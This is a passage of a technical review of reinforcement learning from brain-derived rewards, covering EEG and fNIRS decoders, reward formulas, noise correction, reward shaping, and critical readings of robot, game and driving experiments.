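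### Reading performance from blood oxygen

The exact moment matters less with fNIRS, because the signal is too slow to isolate one action. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) proposed NEURO-LOOP, a framework that would train agents on fNIRS signals from the front of the brain. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot that picked up and placed a block, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and the game Flappy Bird. Each person did three or four of the six combinations of task and role, for two to five minutes each. When people only watched, the agent played well and then, at a random point, began playing badly. The researchers tried to tell good play from bad with classifiers that used windows of about five to seven seconds.

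The scores are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of bad play detected. Chance was 0.50. "Same group" means the classifier was trained on other data from the people it was tested on.

| Task | Same group | New person | New person, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
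| Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The classifier did no better than guessing on a new person, and fine-tuning on about a fifth of that person's data helped a little. Santaniello and colleagues report an average relative gain of 17%, but the scores in the table imply about 13%, a rise from 0.49 to 0.55. Models trained on a single person did much better, scoring 0.79, and scored 0.75 when separating good, mediocre and terrible play. The scores for people the model was trained on would be too high if neighbouring windows ended up in both the training and the test data, because six-second windows taken every second or two share most of their data with their neighbours.

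The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to estimate how far each action was from a good one. Among people who were watching, their models explained about 77% of the variation for those whose data they had been trained on, but failed on new people. Participants also described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", which may have weakened the signal. The dataset is encouraging evidence that fNIRS carries some information about how well an agent is doing, but it gives little support for a headset that works on anyone.

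### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, most of the alarms from a decoder with a balanced accuracy of 80% can be false. Suppose the decoder detects 80% of errors and recognises 80% of correct actions, and the machine errs in 10% of its actions. In 1,000 actions there are 100 errors, and the decoder raises an alarm for 80 of them. It also raises an alarm for 180 of the 900 correct actions. Only 80 of the 260 alarms, about 31%, correspond to errors.

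The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the machine errs. If half its actions were wrong, 80% of the alarms would be real, but if only 1% were wrong, about 4% would be. Alarms become less trustworthy as the machine improves. Experiments seldom show this because they usually make the machine err 20% or 30% of the time, partly to collect enough examples. When errors are rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than detecting every error. The touch experiment's decoder would do much better because it recognised 99.2% of correct actions. At an error rate of 10%, about 93% of its alarms would be real.

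The probability p has the same weakness. Poole and Lee repeated error examples when training EEGNet until they were as common as correct ones, a standard way to stop a network from ignoring the rare class. For a decoder trained this way, p = 0.8 means four-to-one odds of an error only if errors and correct actions are equally common. At an error rate of 10%, the starting odds are one to nine. Multiplying them by four gives odds of four to nine, again a probability of about 31%.

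How much false alarms matter depends on the use. A robot that stopped at every alarm would make more than twice as many wrong stops as right ones. False alarms matter less for a learning agent because, as with the robot arm, the decoder's mistakes average out over many rewards, and an action's average reward doesn't depend on how rare errors are.

### Turning a probability into a reward

An engineer can apply a threshold to p, the decoder's estimated probability of an error, and give the agent one of two rewards, as Iturrate and colleagues did with the robot arm. Calculating the reward directly from p instead preserves the decoder's degree of confidence. Kim uses r = 1 − p. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) uses r = 0.5 − p, which is close to zero when the decoder is uncertain, then multiplies r by a weight α and adds it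 to the ordinary task reward.

| p | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The difference matters because r = 1 − p is never negative. Even an action that the decoder considers 90% likely to be an error earns a small reward, so a robot can increase its total by prolonging the episode. Suppose a robot is holding a can just above its destination, and putting it down earns 5 points and ends the episode. With a weight α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, if the robot hovers instead and p stays at 0.2, it earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points at each step. The discounted total is 0.08 / (1 − 0.99) = 8 points, which is more than the robot would earn by putting the can down.

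With r = 0.5 − p, the same hovering is worth 3 points, so the robot puts the can down. The centred version only reduces the problem, because the robot would still hover if finishing earned 2 points. Its main advantage is that an observer would probably come to see endless hovering as a mistake. Once p rose above 0.5, each further step would earn a negative reward, whereas 1 − p is never negative.

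The choice of formula doesn't matter if every episode has the same length, because the two formulas differ by exactly 0.5 per step and their totals therefore differ by the same amount whatever the agent does. Kim's episodes were each 1,000 steps long, so the choice may have done no harm there. It would matter in any task that ends when the job is done. The review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues lists two earlier robot studies that gave a reward of 0 for a detected error and +1 otherwise, and this scheme has the same flaw in principle.

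### What random mistakes cost

Suppose the true reward r is +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, and the decoder flips its sign at random with probability e. The average reward the agent receives is then

(1 − e) × r + e × (−r) = (1 − 2e) × r

Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so a better action still has a higher average reward than a worse one. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero and the signal carries no information, and above 0.5 the agent would learn to do the opposite of what the person wants.

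The flips mean the agent needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples. The number of samples needed to tell two averages apart grows with the spread of the samples and falls with the square of the gap between the averages. The flips multiply that gap by 1 − 2e but leave the rewards scattered between −1 and +1.

| Share of rewards flipped (e) | Average reward shrinks to | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
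| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |

This is a rule of thumb for tasks where the rewards already vary a good deal. If a good action always earned exactly +1, one clean sample would be enough, and noise would increase the number of samples needed by a larger factor. The rule still shows why a few points of accuracy matter a lot. If a decoder's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a new person, someone has to spend more than twice as long watching.

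The ranking of actions is only safe if the decoded signal is the agent's whole reward. When an engineer adds it to a task reward with weight α, the noise reduces the effective weight to α(1 − 2e), which can change which behaviour comes out best. Flips also have to be equally likely for good and bad actions, and decoders seldom oblige. If f is the share of correct actions that set off a false alarm and m is the share of errors missed, the average becomes

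(1 − f − m) × r + (m − f)

The agent receives the constant term m − f at every step. Lopes-Dias and colleagues measured a miss rate m of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.132, which makes this term about +0.17. A decoder that misses errors more often than it raises false alarms therefore also gives the agent a small reward for prolonging the episode, even with rewards of +1 and −1.

This bias is easy to remove if the two rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces each reward with a substitute whose average equals the true reward. With the rates above, "no error" would earn about +1.46 and "error" about −2.06. A correct action then averages 0.868 × 1.46 − 0.132 × 2.06, which is +1 apart from rounding, and a wrong one averages −1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted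 the idea to language models trained with unreliable automatic checkers and found that it improved their reasoning. The paper also derived a correction that needs only the share of correct answers wrongly rejected. This correction was more stable when the noise was heavy.

The decoder's error rates are hard to know for brain signals because they change with the person, the day and the task. The larger substitute rewards correct the average reward but don't reduce the noise, so the agent still needs the extra data. If the decoder misses some kinds of error more than others, a single pair of rates also can't correct the resulting bias.

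### When extra reward changes the goal

Kim and colleagues add the brain signal to a sparse task reward to speed up learning. This technique, called reward shaping, can backfire even when the signal is perfect. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple example. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal on the right. The designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. A step right now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point per round trip and can eventually earn more by riding back and forth than by reaching the goal. Similarly, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and didn't penalise it for driving away.

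Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This is because F lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right give 3 points for a step right and take away 3 for a step left, so riding back and forth gains nothing extra. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can lead to a worse policy on some tasks. *Potential-Based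 Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that for Q-learning this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the table of values at Φ instead of at zero, which gives the agent a head start without changing the policy it ends up with.

A reward decoded from errors usually isn't potential-based. With r = 0.5 − p, a sequence of moves that all look fine gets a positive reward at every step, even if it leads back to where it began. Without discounting, a potential-based reward would add up to zero over the same loop. The decoded reward also depends on things outside the agent's state, such as whether the observer was paying attention and what they expected.

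The prediction error in the dopamine theory would qualify. It is δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s), the reward plus a potential-based term whose potential is the observer's own expectations, V. Adding δ to the task reward would leave the best policy unchanged if the decoder could recover δ exactly, the observer wanted what the task reward measures, and the observer's expectations about each state held steady. An expected success would add almost nothing, so the machine would gain nothing by looping through the same states. But p is an estimate of whether an error occurred, which is much cruder than δ, and an observer's expectations change as they watch the machine learn.

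An engineer who wanted the guarantee could use the decoded signals to estimate how promising each state looks to the observer, and use that estimate as the potential. But a reward of this form can't give the agent a new goal. Kim hopes that brain signals will lead a robot to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles, even when the path is longer and the task reward penalises only collisions. A potential-based reward couldn't do this, because the best policy would still be the one that is best under the task reward alone. The brain signal can add such a preference only if it can change the goal, and then errors in the signal can change the goal too.

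## Agents trained with rewards read from the brain

An agent can in principle learn from a decoder that is right only 60% or 70% of the time. Learning also depends on how many reactions the algorithm needs and on the observer, who may get bored or come to expect mistakes. Since 2010, researchers have tested this approach on robot arms, simple games and simulated vehicles. In some studies, a person watched the agent while it learned, which tests every step from the mistake to the reward. Others used recordings of people who never saw the agent, so they didn't test how an observer reacts to the agent's mistakes.

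### From a cursor to a robot arm

In *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010) proposed taking a robot's reward from the EEG of someone watching it, so that the person wouldn't have to type in a reward on every trial. Their decoder could distinguish several levels of error in single trials. They showed that reinforcement learning algorithms could use the decoded rewards to learn new tasks similar to the original one.

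The robot arm with 13 positions came from a 2015 study by Iturrate and colleagues that made the task more realistic in stages. Volunteers taught a cursor that moved along a line of eight positions, then a simulated arm, and finally the real arm. All three learned to reach several targets. The same decoder could be used for every target in an experiment, because an ErrP signals that a move is wrong for whatever target the person has in mind.

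These tasks were small enough for an agent to learn the value of each move separately. With 13 positions and at most four moves from each, the arm's table had no more than 52 values, so 100 moves gave it about two tries per value on average. A robot that relies on cameras or distance sensors may never encounter exactly the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from the reactions it gets.

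### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), the user decided what the robot should do, whereas Iturrate and colleagues had chosen the targets themselves. (The lead author, Su Kyoung Kim, is not the Suzie Kim whose reward formula r = 1 − p was described earlier.) A person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm moved left, right or forward. The arm had to learn which movement went with which gesture, and its only reward during the session came from the person's brain activity.

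The algorithm, LinUCB, is meant for problems in which each choice stands alone and doesn't affect the next one. A sensor turned every gesture into a list x of four numbers, three for the orientation of the hand and one for how tightly it was closed. For each movement a, the algorithm calculated

score(a) = θ_a · x + α × √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

and chose the movement with the highest score. The first term is the reward the robot expects, a weighted sum of the gesture's features with weights θ_a learned from earlier feedback. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_a records the gestures for which the robot has already tried movement a, so the bonus shrinks with experience. The constant α, set to 2, controls how much the robot explores.

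To train the decoder, the volunteers watched a preprogrammed robot that made the wrong movement 11% of the time. The decoder then checked two overlapping stretches of EEG after each movement. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error signal in either stretch, and 0 otherwise. This rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. That trade-off suits the algorithm because a missed error rewards a wrong movement, while a false alarm only withholds the reward for a right one.

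Seven people took part with a simulated arm and seven with a real one, including two who did both.

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, mean and range | 91% (84–99%) | 90% (73–98%) |
| Errors detected | 95% | 87% |
| Correct movements recognised | 86% | 93% |
| Movements that matched the gesture | 89% of 90 | 92% of 60 |

The decoder's accuracy is impressive but rests on few errors, since the real arm made only 34 across all seven people. For the two people with a balanced accuracy of 73%, the decoder missed three of six errors for one and three of seven for the other, so detecting one more would have raised each score by several points.

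An arm that guessed would have been right a third of the time, but Kim and colleagues had already trained the algorithm on three examples of each gesture, recorded from another person, with simulated feedback that was always correct. They didn't test how well the arm would have done with that training alone. But with the simulated arm, mistakes became significantly rarer in the second half of the session (p < 0.016). This suggests that the algorithm learned something from the brain signal, though people may also have learned to make gestures that the sensor could read.

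The follow-up by Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner (2020), *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, gives better evidence. Eight people used a real arm that had received the preliminary training, and seven of them also used one that hadn't. The researchers introduced a fourth gesture partway through. Without preliminary training, the arm made many mistakes in the first third of the session and significantly fewer in the second, even though the new gesture made the task harder. ErrPs were the arm's only source of reward, so this drop is good evidence that it learned from them. It still made more mistakes in the final third than the arm with preliminary training.

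The follow-up also bears on the worry that observers who expect mistakes will react to them weakly. The decoder missed more errors when the arm had no preliminary training (p < 0.015), which could mean that the observers' reactions had weakened. But the arm also made more errors in that condition, so there were more to miss. The same problem affects the correlation between the decoder's mistakes and the arm's, which was 0.89 without preliminary training and 0.68 with it. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that learning depends on the decoder. It probably does, but a decoder that always missed one error in five would also produce a correlation, because it would miss more errors whenever the arm made more.

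### Guiding exploration instead of setting the reward

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, tried a harder task with a much worse decoder. A simulated wheeled robot had to cross an 11-by-12-metre area to a fixed goal without hitting obstacles. At each step it could move forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right. The best route took 17 to 19 steps. The task reward was sparse. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for every other step. A robot moving at random almost never reached the goal.

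Akinola and colleagues had seven people each watch the robot for about 45 minutes. Using the decoded signal as the reward would have required a person to watch the entire training. For about the first 20 minutes, the robot moved at random to provide training data for the decoder, and a search algorithm labelled each move as right or wrong by comparing it with the best route. For the next 25 minutes, the robot learned from the decoded signals. It acted once every 1.5 seconds, so this session produced 1,000 reactions per person.

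A small neural network used these reactions to predict how likely the observer was to approve of each action in each situation. This gave the robot a rough policy, which was to choose the action most likely to be approved. The robot then trained without an observer, using only the sparse task reward. At first, it followed the rough policy in 80% of its attempts. That share fell steadily to zero by the halfway point, after which the robot used only what it had learned from the task reward.

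This design can work with a poor decoder because the rough policy only has to bring the robot to the goal occasionally. Once the robot has reached the goal, the task reward can correct errors learned from the brain signals. Akinola and colleagues first tested this with a simulated observer whose judgements were right 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. At 60% and above, the robot learned about as well as one with a hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal and facing it. The robot with only the sparse reward failed to learn the task.

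The results with real people followed the same pattern. Guidance from the five observers whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate helped the robot learn, while guidance from the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate, did not. The limit of about 60% applies to this method and this task, but only about three percentage points separated the decoders that helped from those that did not. If 40% of rewards had the wrong sign, an agent that used them directly would need roughly 25 times as much data as with error-free rewards.

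An agent trained with the hand-written reward also solved the task, and to train the decoder, the researchers needed an algorithm that could already identify the right moves. They suggest training the decoder on a simpler task, where the right moves are easier to label. They also kept the goal fixed and varied the starting point only within a square 20 centimetres wide, because 1,000 noisy labels wouldn't have been enough for a goal that moved.

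The brain signal was never part of the reward, so it couldn't change the robot's final goal. As with potential-based shaping, this keeps the decoder's mistakes from changing the task, but it also prevents observers from teaching the robot a preference that isn't in the task reward.

### Getting more from fewer reactions

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from five people as they watched an agent play three simple games. The agent had to move a cursor along a line to a target, catch falling eggs with a cart, or get through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. A decoder trained and tested on the same game rated a wrong move as more likely to be an error than a right move 77% of the time for the cursor, 83% for the eggs and 89% for the maze. A decoder trained on the egg game was right 81% of the time on the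 maze. This is useful because the right moves in the egg game are obvious, so researchers can label the training data without first solving the maze.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of using the signal. In the simple version, which they call "full access", the agent received a penalty whenever the decoder found an ErrP. This method required a person's reaction to every move throughout training. In the other, people reacted only to 10 or 20 sample games before training began. A search algorithm generated these games to cover much of the maze while staying fairly close to good play.

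The agent needed a way to generalise from the sample games without trusting every label. Xu and colleagues assumed that an observer has some idea of how valuable each move a is in each position s, written Q(s, a), and considers it the right move with probability

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over all the moves a′ available and α controls how strongly the observer favours the best one. Training adjusted Q so that moves without an ErrP became more probable and moves with one became less probable. A single wrong label therefore shifts a probability instead of fixing a verdict.

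Xu and colleagues then turned these values back into rewards by reversing the relation that Q-learning uses to work out values from rewards. The extra reward for a move from s to s′ was Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′), with a correction to smooth it across positions that the sample games hadn't covered. They reduced the weight on this reward from 3 at the start of training to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.07 after 300. As in the navigation experiment, the brain signal guided the agent early in training, before the task reward took over.

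With 20 sample games, the agent needed an average of 506 reactions per person, about 76% fewer than the 2,070 needed with full access. It learned 2.25 times as fast as an agent without brain signals and, surprisingly, faster than the agent with full access. A likely reason is that full access applied each penalty directly, including mistaken ones, while the learned reward combined evidence from many moves.

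Some of the speed-up may have come from the sample games rather than the brain signals. The search algorithm learned from the result of each game before generating the next, so the later games may have contained more good moves regardless of the observers' reactions. The agent trained without brain signals didn't have these games. Training on the same games with shuffled labels would have shown how much the observers contributed.

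Xu and colleagues probably also based the full-access results on recorded reactions to the same moves, rather than on people watching live. Each session lasted less than 15 minutes, with one move every 1.5 seconds, which allows at most 600 reactions. A single full-access run needed about 2,070 reactions, or 52 minutes of watching, and the results are averages over ten runs. Using recordings is a reasonable shortcut in a small maze, where the agent often makes the same move from the same square. But a recorded reaction can't change as the agent improves and the observer's expectations shift.

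### A simulated arm and a borrowed dataset

In 2025, researchers at Korea University reported training a simulated robot arm on the most ambitious task so far, which was to pick up a can and carry it to a goal on a table without hitting any of four obstacles. They trained the arm for 150,000 steps with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. Kim's master's thesis and Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, both describe this experiment.

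Kim compared three kinds of reward. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also covered how well the arm followed an ideal path. The brain-derived reward added the decoder's output to the sparse reward at every step. Kim used EEG from 12 people for the brain-derived reward and trained the arm five times with each person's data. The table gives averages and spreads.

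| | Sparse | Brain-derived | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, first third of training | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.18 |
| Success, middle third | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.41 |
| Success, final third | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |
| Path efficiency, final third (higher is better) | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.74 ± 0.24 |
| Deviation from the ideal path, final third (lower is better) | 0.52 ± 0.17 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

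The brain-derived reward did far better than the sparse one, which hardly ever led to success, but it produced only about 72% as many successes as the dense reward. Its paths were no more efficient than those from the sparse reward, and only the deviation from the ideal path was close to the dense result. These results support a weaker claim than Kim's conclusion that the brain-derived reward performed comparably to the dense one. Kim attributes the less efficient paths to the goal, which was to match the user's preferences and not to find the shortest route, but the experiment didn't measure those preferences.

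The spreads are too large for a precise comparison. If every arm had succeeded about half the time, success rates measured over five attempts would have had a spread of about 0.22. A spread of 0.45 means that many arms succeeded almost every time and many others almost never. The strength of the evidence from the 0.15 gap between the brain-derived and dense rewards depends on the number of independent runs. With 60 runs for each, the gap would be about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that the dense reward was better. If the dense average came from only five runs, which is possible because that condition didn't use EEG, chance could easily explain the gap. Either way, the data don't show that the two rewards were equally good.

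A more basic problem is that nobody watched the arm during its training. Kim instead fed the decoder EEG recordings from Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, as if they were live. The participants in that study had interacted with a humanoid robot in a different task.

The results then depend on how Kim matched the recordings to the arm's movements. The thesis and the paper refer to "time-aligned epochs", meaning stretches of EEG aligned to an event, but they don't explain how recordings made with one robot were matched to movements of another. The follow-up, by Kim, Shin and Jang, describes streaming the recordings one after another but also gives no rule for matching them. There are two main possibilities for how the matching was done.

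The recordings may have arrived in a fixed or random order, regardless of what the arm was doing. If so, the decoder would have given a movement toward an obstacle the same average reward as a movement away from it, and the arm couldn't have learned from the signal which was better. Any improvement would have come from something else, such as a change in how the algorithm explored or luck in the training runs.

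Alternatively, a rule may have classified each movement, for instance by its distance from the ideal path, and then selected a matching "error" or "no error" recording. In that case, the rule already determined which movements were wrong, and the EEG only made the reward less reliable, because the decoder sometimes misread the recording. The brain-derived reward would have amounted to a hand-written dense reward with realistic noise.

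The results don't show which of these happened. The increase in success from 0.00 to 0.39 is easier to explain if the recordings matched the arm's behaviour. But Kim reports gains even for people whose decoders were barely better than chance, which is hard to explain if the benefit came from information in their EEG. Shuffling the recordings would distinguish the two, because if the arm still learned just as well, the brain signals weren't responsible.

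Neither possibility supports the hope that the arm learned to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles because people preferred it. The 12 people never saw the arm or the objects on its table, so their recordings can't show how close they wanted it to get to those objects.

Because of the replay, it is also unclear how long a person would have to watch the agent. The decoder used two seconds of EEG at a time, so if each of the 150,000 steps needed its own recording, one training run would take a person about 83 hours. Akinola and colleagues needed 25 minutes of feedback per person. A live version of the Korea University method would have to collect far fewer reactions and generalise from them.

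### How much weight to give the signal

When an engineer adds brain-derived reward to a task reward, the weight on the brain-derived reward determines how much of one the agent will give up for the other. The best weight differed between the two Korea University experiments. In the thesis, a weight of 0.7 produced faster learning and a higher total reward than 0.1 or 0.4. In the follow-up, which used a similar task, 0.3 worked best among weights from 0.1 to 0.5.

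| Weight | Success | Path efficiency | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

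Success and collisions were both lowest at a weight of 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that this weight amplified the noise in the brain signal and made the arm overcautious. This is plausible, but the spread in collisions is about eight times the average, so a few bad runs could have changed how the weights ranked. They also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but weights of 0.1 and 0.2 produced more collisions on average than the sparse reward, and 0.3 produced only slightly fewer. The clearest trend in the table is that success fell at the highest weights, though this also needs to be replicated.

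Several differences could explain why the thesis favoured a higher weight. The thesis compared weights by total reward, which included a bonus for staying near the ideal path, while the follow-up's table gives success rates. The follow-up also trained for longer (250,000 steps instead of 150,000), which may be why its sparse reward led to some success, leaving less for the brain signal to improve. Its reward was also 0.5 − p instead of 1 − p, which could affect how quickly the algorithm finds the best behaviour even if all episodes are the same length.

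The weight on the brain-derived reward has to be judged against the size of the task reward, because the brain-derived reward arrives at every step. With a weight of 0.7 and a reward of 1 − p, a 1,000-step episode could earn up to 700 points from the brain signal. With a weight of 0.3 and a reward of 0.5 − p, the maximum is 150. The reward for delivering the can determines whether the brain signal has a small influence on the arm or becomes its main goal. The decoder's accuracy also matters because noise shrinks the effective weight, so a weight that works for one person's decoder may be too high or too low for another's.

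### A reward model for driving

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the brain signal so that they didn't need an observer. They recorded people driving in virtual reality behind a car that sometimes braked without warning. They used data from 20 of the 32 participants because the others had motion sickness or weren't engaged enough.

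The signal was the P3, a positive peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event, rather than an ErrP. The P3 tends to grow with surprise and effort, and here it was larger when the driver had to brake than when an automatic system braked. It therefore indicates that something demanding has happened, but not whether anyone has made a mistake.

A small neural network learned to predict from images of the road whether a braking event would produce a strong or weak P3, with 82% accuracy. During training, the driving agent lost up to one point per step, depending on the predicted probability of a strong response. It also received rewards for keeping a suitable distance and penalties for collisions and standing still. Because the network needed only images, the agent could train for a million steps without anyone wearing an EEG cap.

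Zhuang and colleagues tested the agent on braking and on left turns across traffic, in simulated towns where it hadn't trained. They trained five copies of each agent. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the distance covered with a penalty for collisions.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers, then reinforcement learning | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
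| Reward model from human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward model from brain signals | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The improvement over reinforcement learning alone is large for emergency braking. The 13-point lead over the reward model trained on human comparisons is less convincing, because its standard error is about 22 points if the spreads are standard deviations over the five copies. The 12-point advantage over reinforcement learning alone in left turns has a standard error of about 10 points and could also be chance. Testing against the human-comparison model is still valuable, because few studies of brain-derived rewards include a version trained on people's deliberate choices. To train that model, three people made 2,000 comparisons between two-second clips, which took about 10 hours.

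It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed. The network may have learned a simple pattern, such as strong responses when the car in front looks large. A penalty based on that pattern would teach an agent to keep its distance, but an engineer could write the same penalty without brain recordings. One way to test this would be to train the network on another measure of the same events, such as how hard the drivers braked, and see whether the agent did equally well.

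The reward also depends more on the situation than on whether the agent chose the right action. An agent that brakes perfectly after the car ahead stops suddenly can lose as many points as one that caused the danger by driving too close. The reward still encourages safer driving if careful agents end up in fewer dangerous scenes.

### Live and replayed feedback

The experiments differ in what the recorded people were reacting to, and this determines what their results can show.

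| Experiment | What people reacted to | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues, cursor and arms | The device as it learned | Live |
| Kim and colleagues, gestures | The robot as it learned | Live |
| Kim and colleagues, added gesture | The robot as it learned | Live |
| Akinola and colleagues, navigation | The robot as it learned a rough policy | Live, then no observer |
| Xu and colleagues, maze | Sample games before training | Recorded in advance, probably reused |
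| Kim, simulated arm | A different robot in another experiment | Replayed |
| Kim and colleagues, feedback weights | A different robot in another experiment | Replayed |
| Zhuang and colleagues, driving | Traffic while they drove themselves | Predicted from recordings |

Only live feedback can show that an observer notices an agent's mistakes, keeps paying attention and still reacts usefully as the agent improves. The live experiments show that this works for sessions of up to about half an hour, when the agent has a few choices at each step and the observer understands the goal. Each experiment involved only seven to twelve people, partly because every repetition takes more of somebody's time. Running an algorithm ten times with different settings would require a person to watch ten times, and they would become more tired and learn what to expect.

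Replay is better suited to comparing algorithms, because researchers can run each one many times on the same recordings. Real EEG is also a more demanding test than randomly flipped rewards, because a decoder's mistakes may cluster in certain people or moments. For the test to be informative, researchers have to state how they matched recordings to actions and show that performance drops when they shuffle the recordings. Even then, the result shows only that an algorithm can tolerate that kind of noise, not that a person would have noticed the agent's mistakes.

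Recording reactions to the actual task in advance, as Xu and colleagues did, is a useful compromise. The reactions concern the same moves the agent will later make, and the algorithm can reuse them without keeping anyone in the laboratory. The main risk is that the agent will discover behaviour that nobody saw in the sample games. The reward for that behaviour would be a guess, and more training on the same recordings wouldn't correct it, so the researchers would have to bring the observers back to watch the new behaviour.

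## Using the signal to correct an action or infer a goal

A machine can use a brain signal as a correction, which changes a particular action or an estimate of what the person wants, rather than as a reward to maximise. When the robot arm with 13 positions moved the wrong way, its controller received a reward of −1 and gradually learned to avoid that move. A different controller could have used the same ErrP to move the arm straight back, or to lower its estimated probability that the target lay in that direction. A machine that only undoes its mistakes may repeat them, because it doesn't have to learn from them.

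### Undoing an action

Brain-computer interfaces that respond to imagined movements often misread the user. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an interface by Ferrez and Millán that returned the cursor to its previous position if it detected an ErrP just after the cursor moved. With two users, this cut the share of wrong commands from about 30% to less than 9%, although the ErrP decoder was right only about 80% of the time. Kreilinger's group tried a similar system with 13 people and raised command accuracy from about 70% to 80%. Artusi's group simulated the method on recordings from six people. Errors fell from 26% to 14%, but the system discarded a fifth of all trials, which users would have had to repeat.

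After undoing an action, the machine has to try again, so whether undoing is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. The table shows what happens in 100 actions if the machine undoes every action the decoder flags as an error. As before, the decoder detects 80% of errors and recognises 80% of correct actions.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong actions undone | Right actions undone | Difference |
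|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 14 | +10 |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| 5% | 4 | 19 | −15 |

If q is the machine's error rate, m the share of errors missed and f the share of correct actions that set off a false alarm, automatic undoing helps when

q × (1 − m) × B > (1 − q) × f × C

Here B is the benefit of undoing a wrong action and C is the harm of undoing a right one. When B and C are equal, undoing is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are real. A decoder that is right 80% of the time then helps only if the machine is wrong more than 20% of the time. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, B must be more than 2.25 times C. That might be true for a robot about to knock something over, but probably not for a cursor.

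This condition helps to explain the mixed results with spellers, which let people type by watching for the letter they want as the system highlights letters in turn. When the speller detects an ErrP, it can delete the letter or replace it with the next most likely one. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that an early test with two people found little or no benefit, while Schmidt's group increased the writing speed of 12 people by 40% on average. Spüler's group found gains for six people with severe motor disabilities. In both successful studies, people gained more if the speller misread them more often, as the condition predicts. Perrin's group found the opposite among 16 people, but those who spelled more accurately in that study also had slightly fewer false alarms, which makes undoing more useful.

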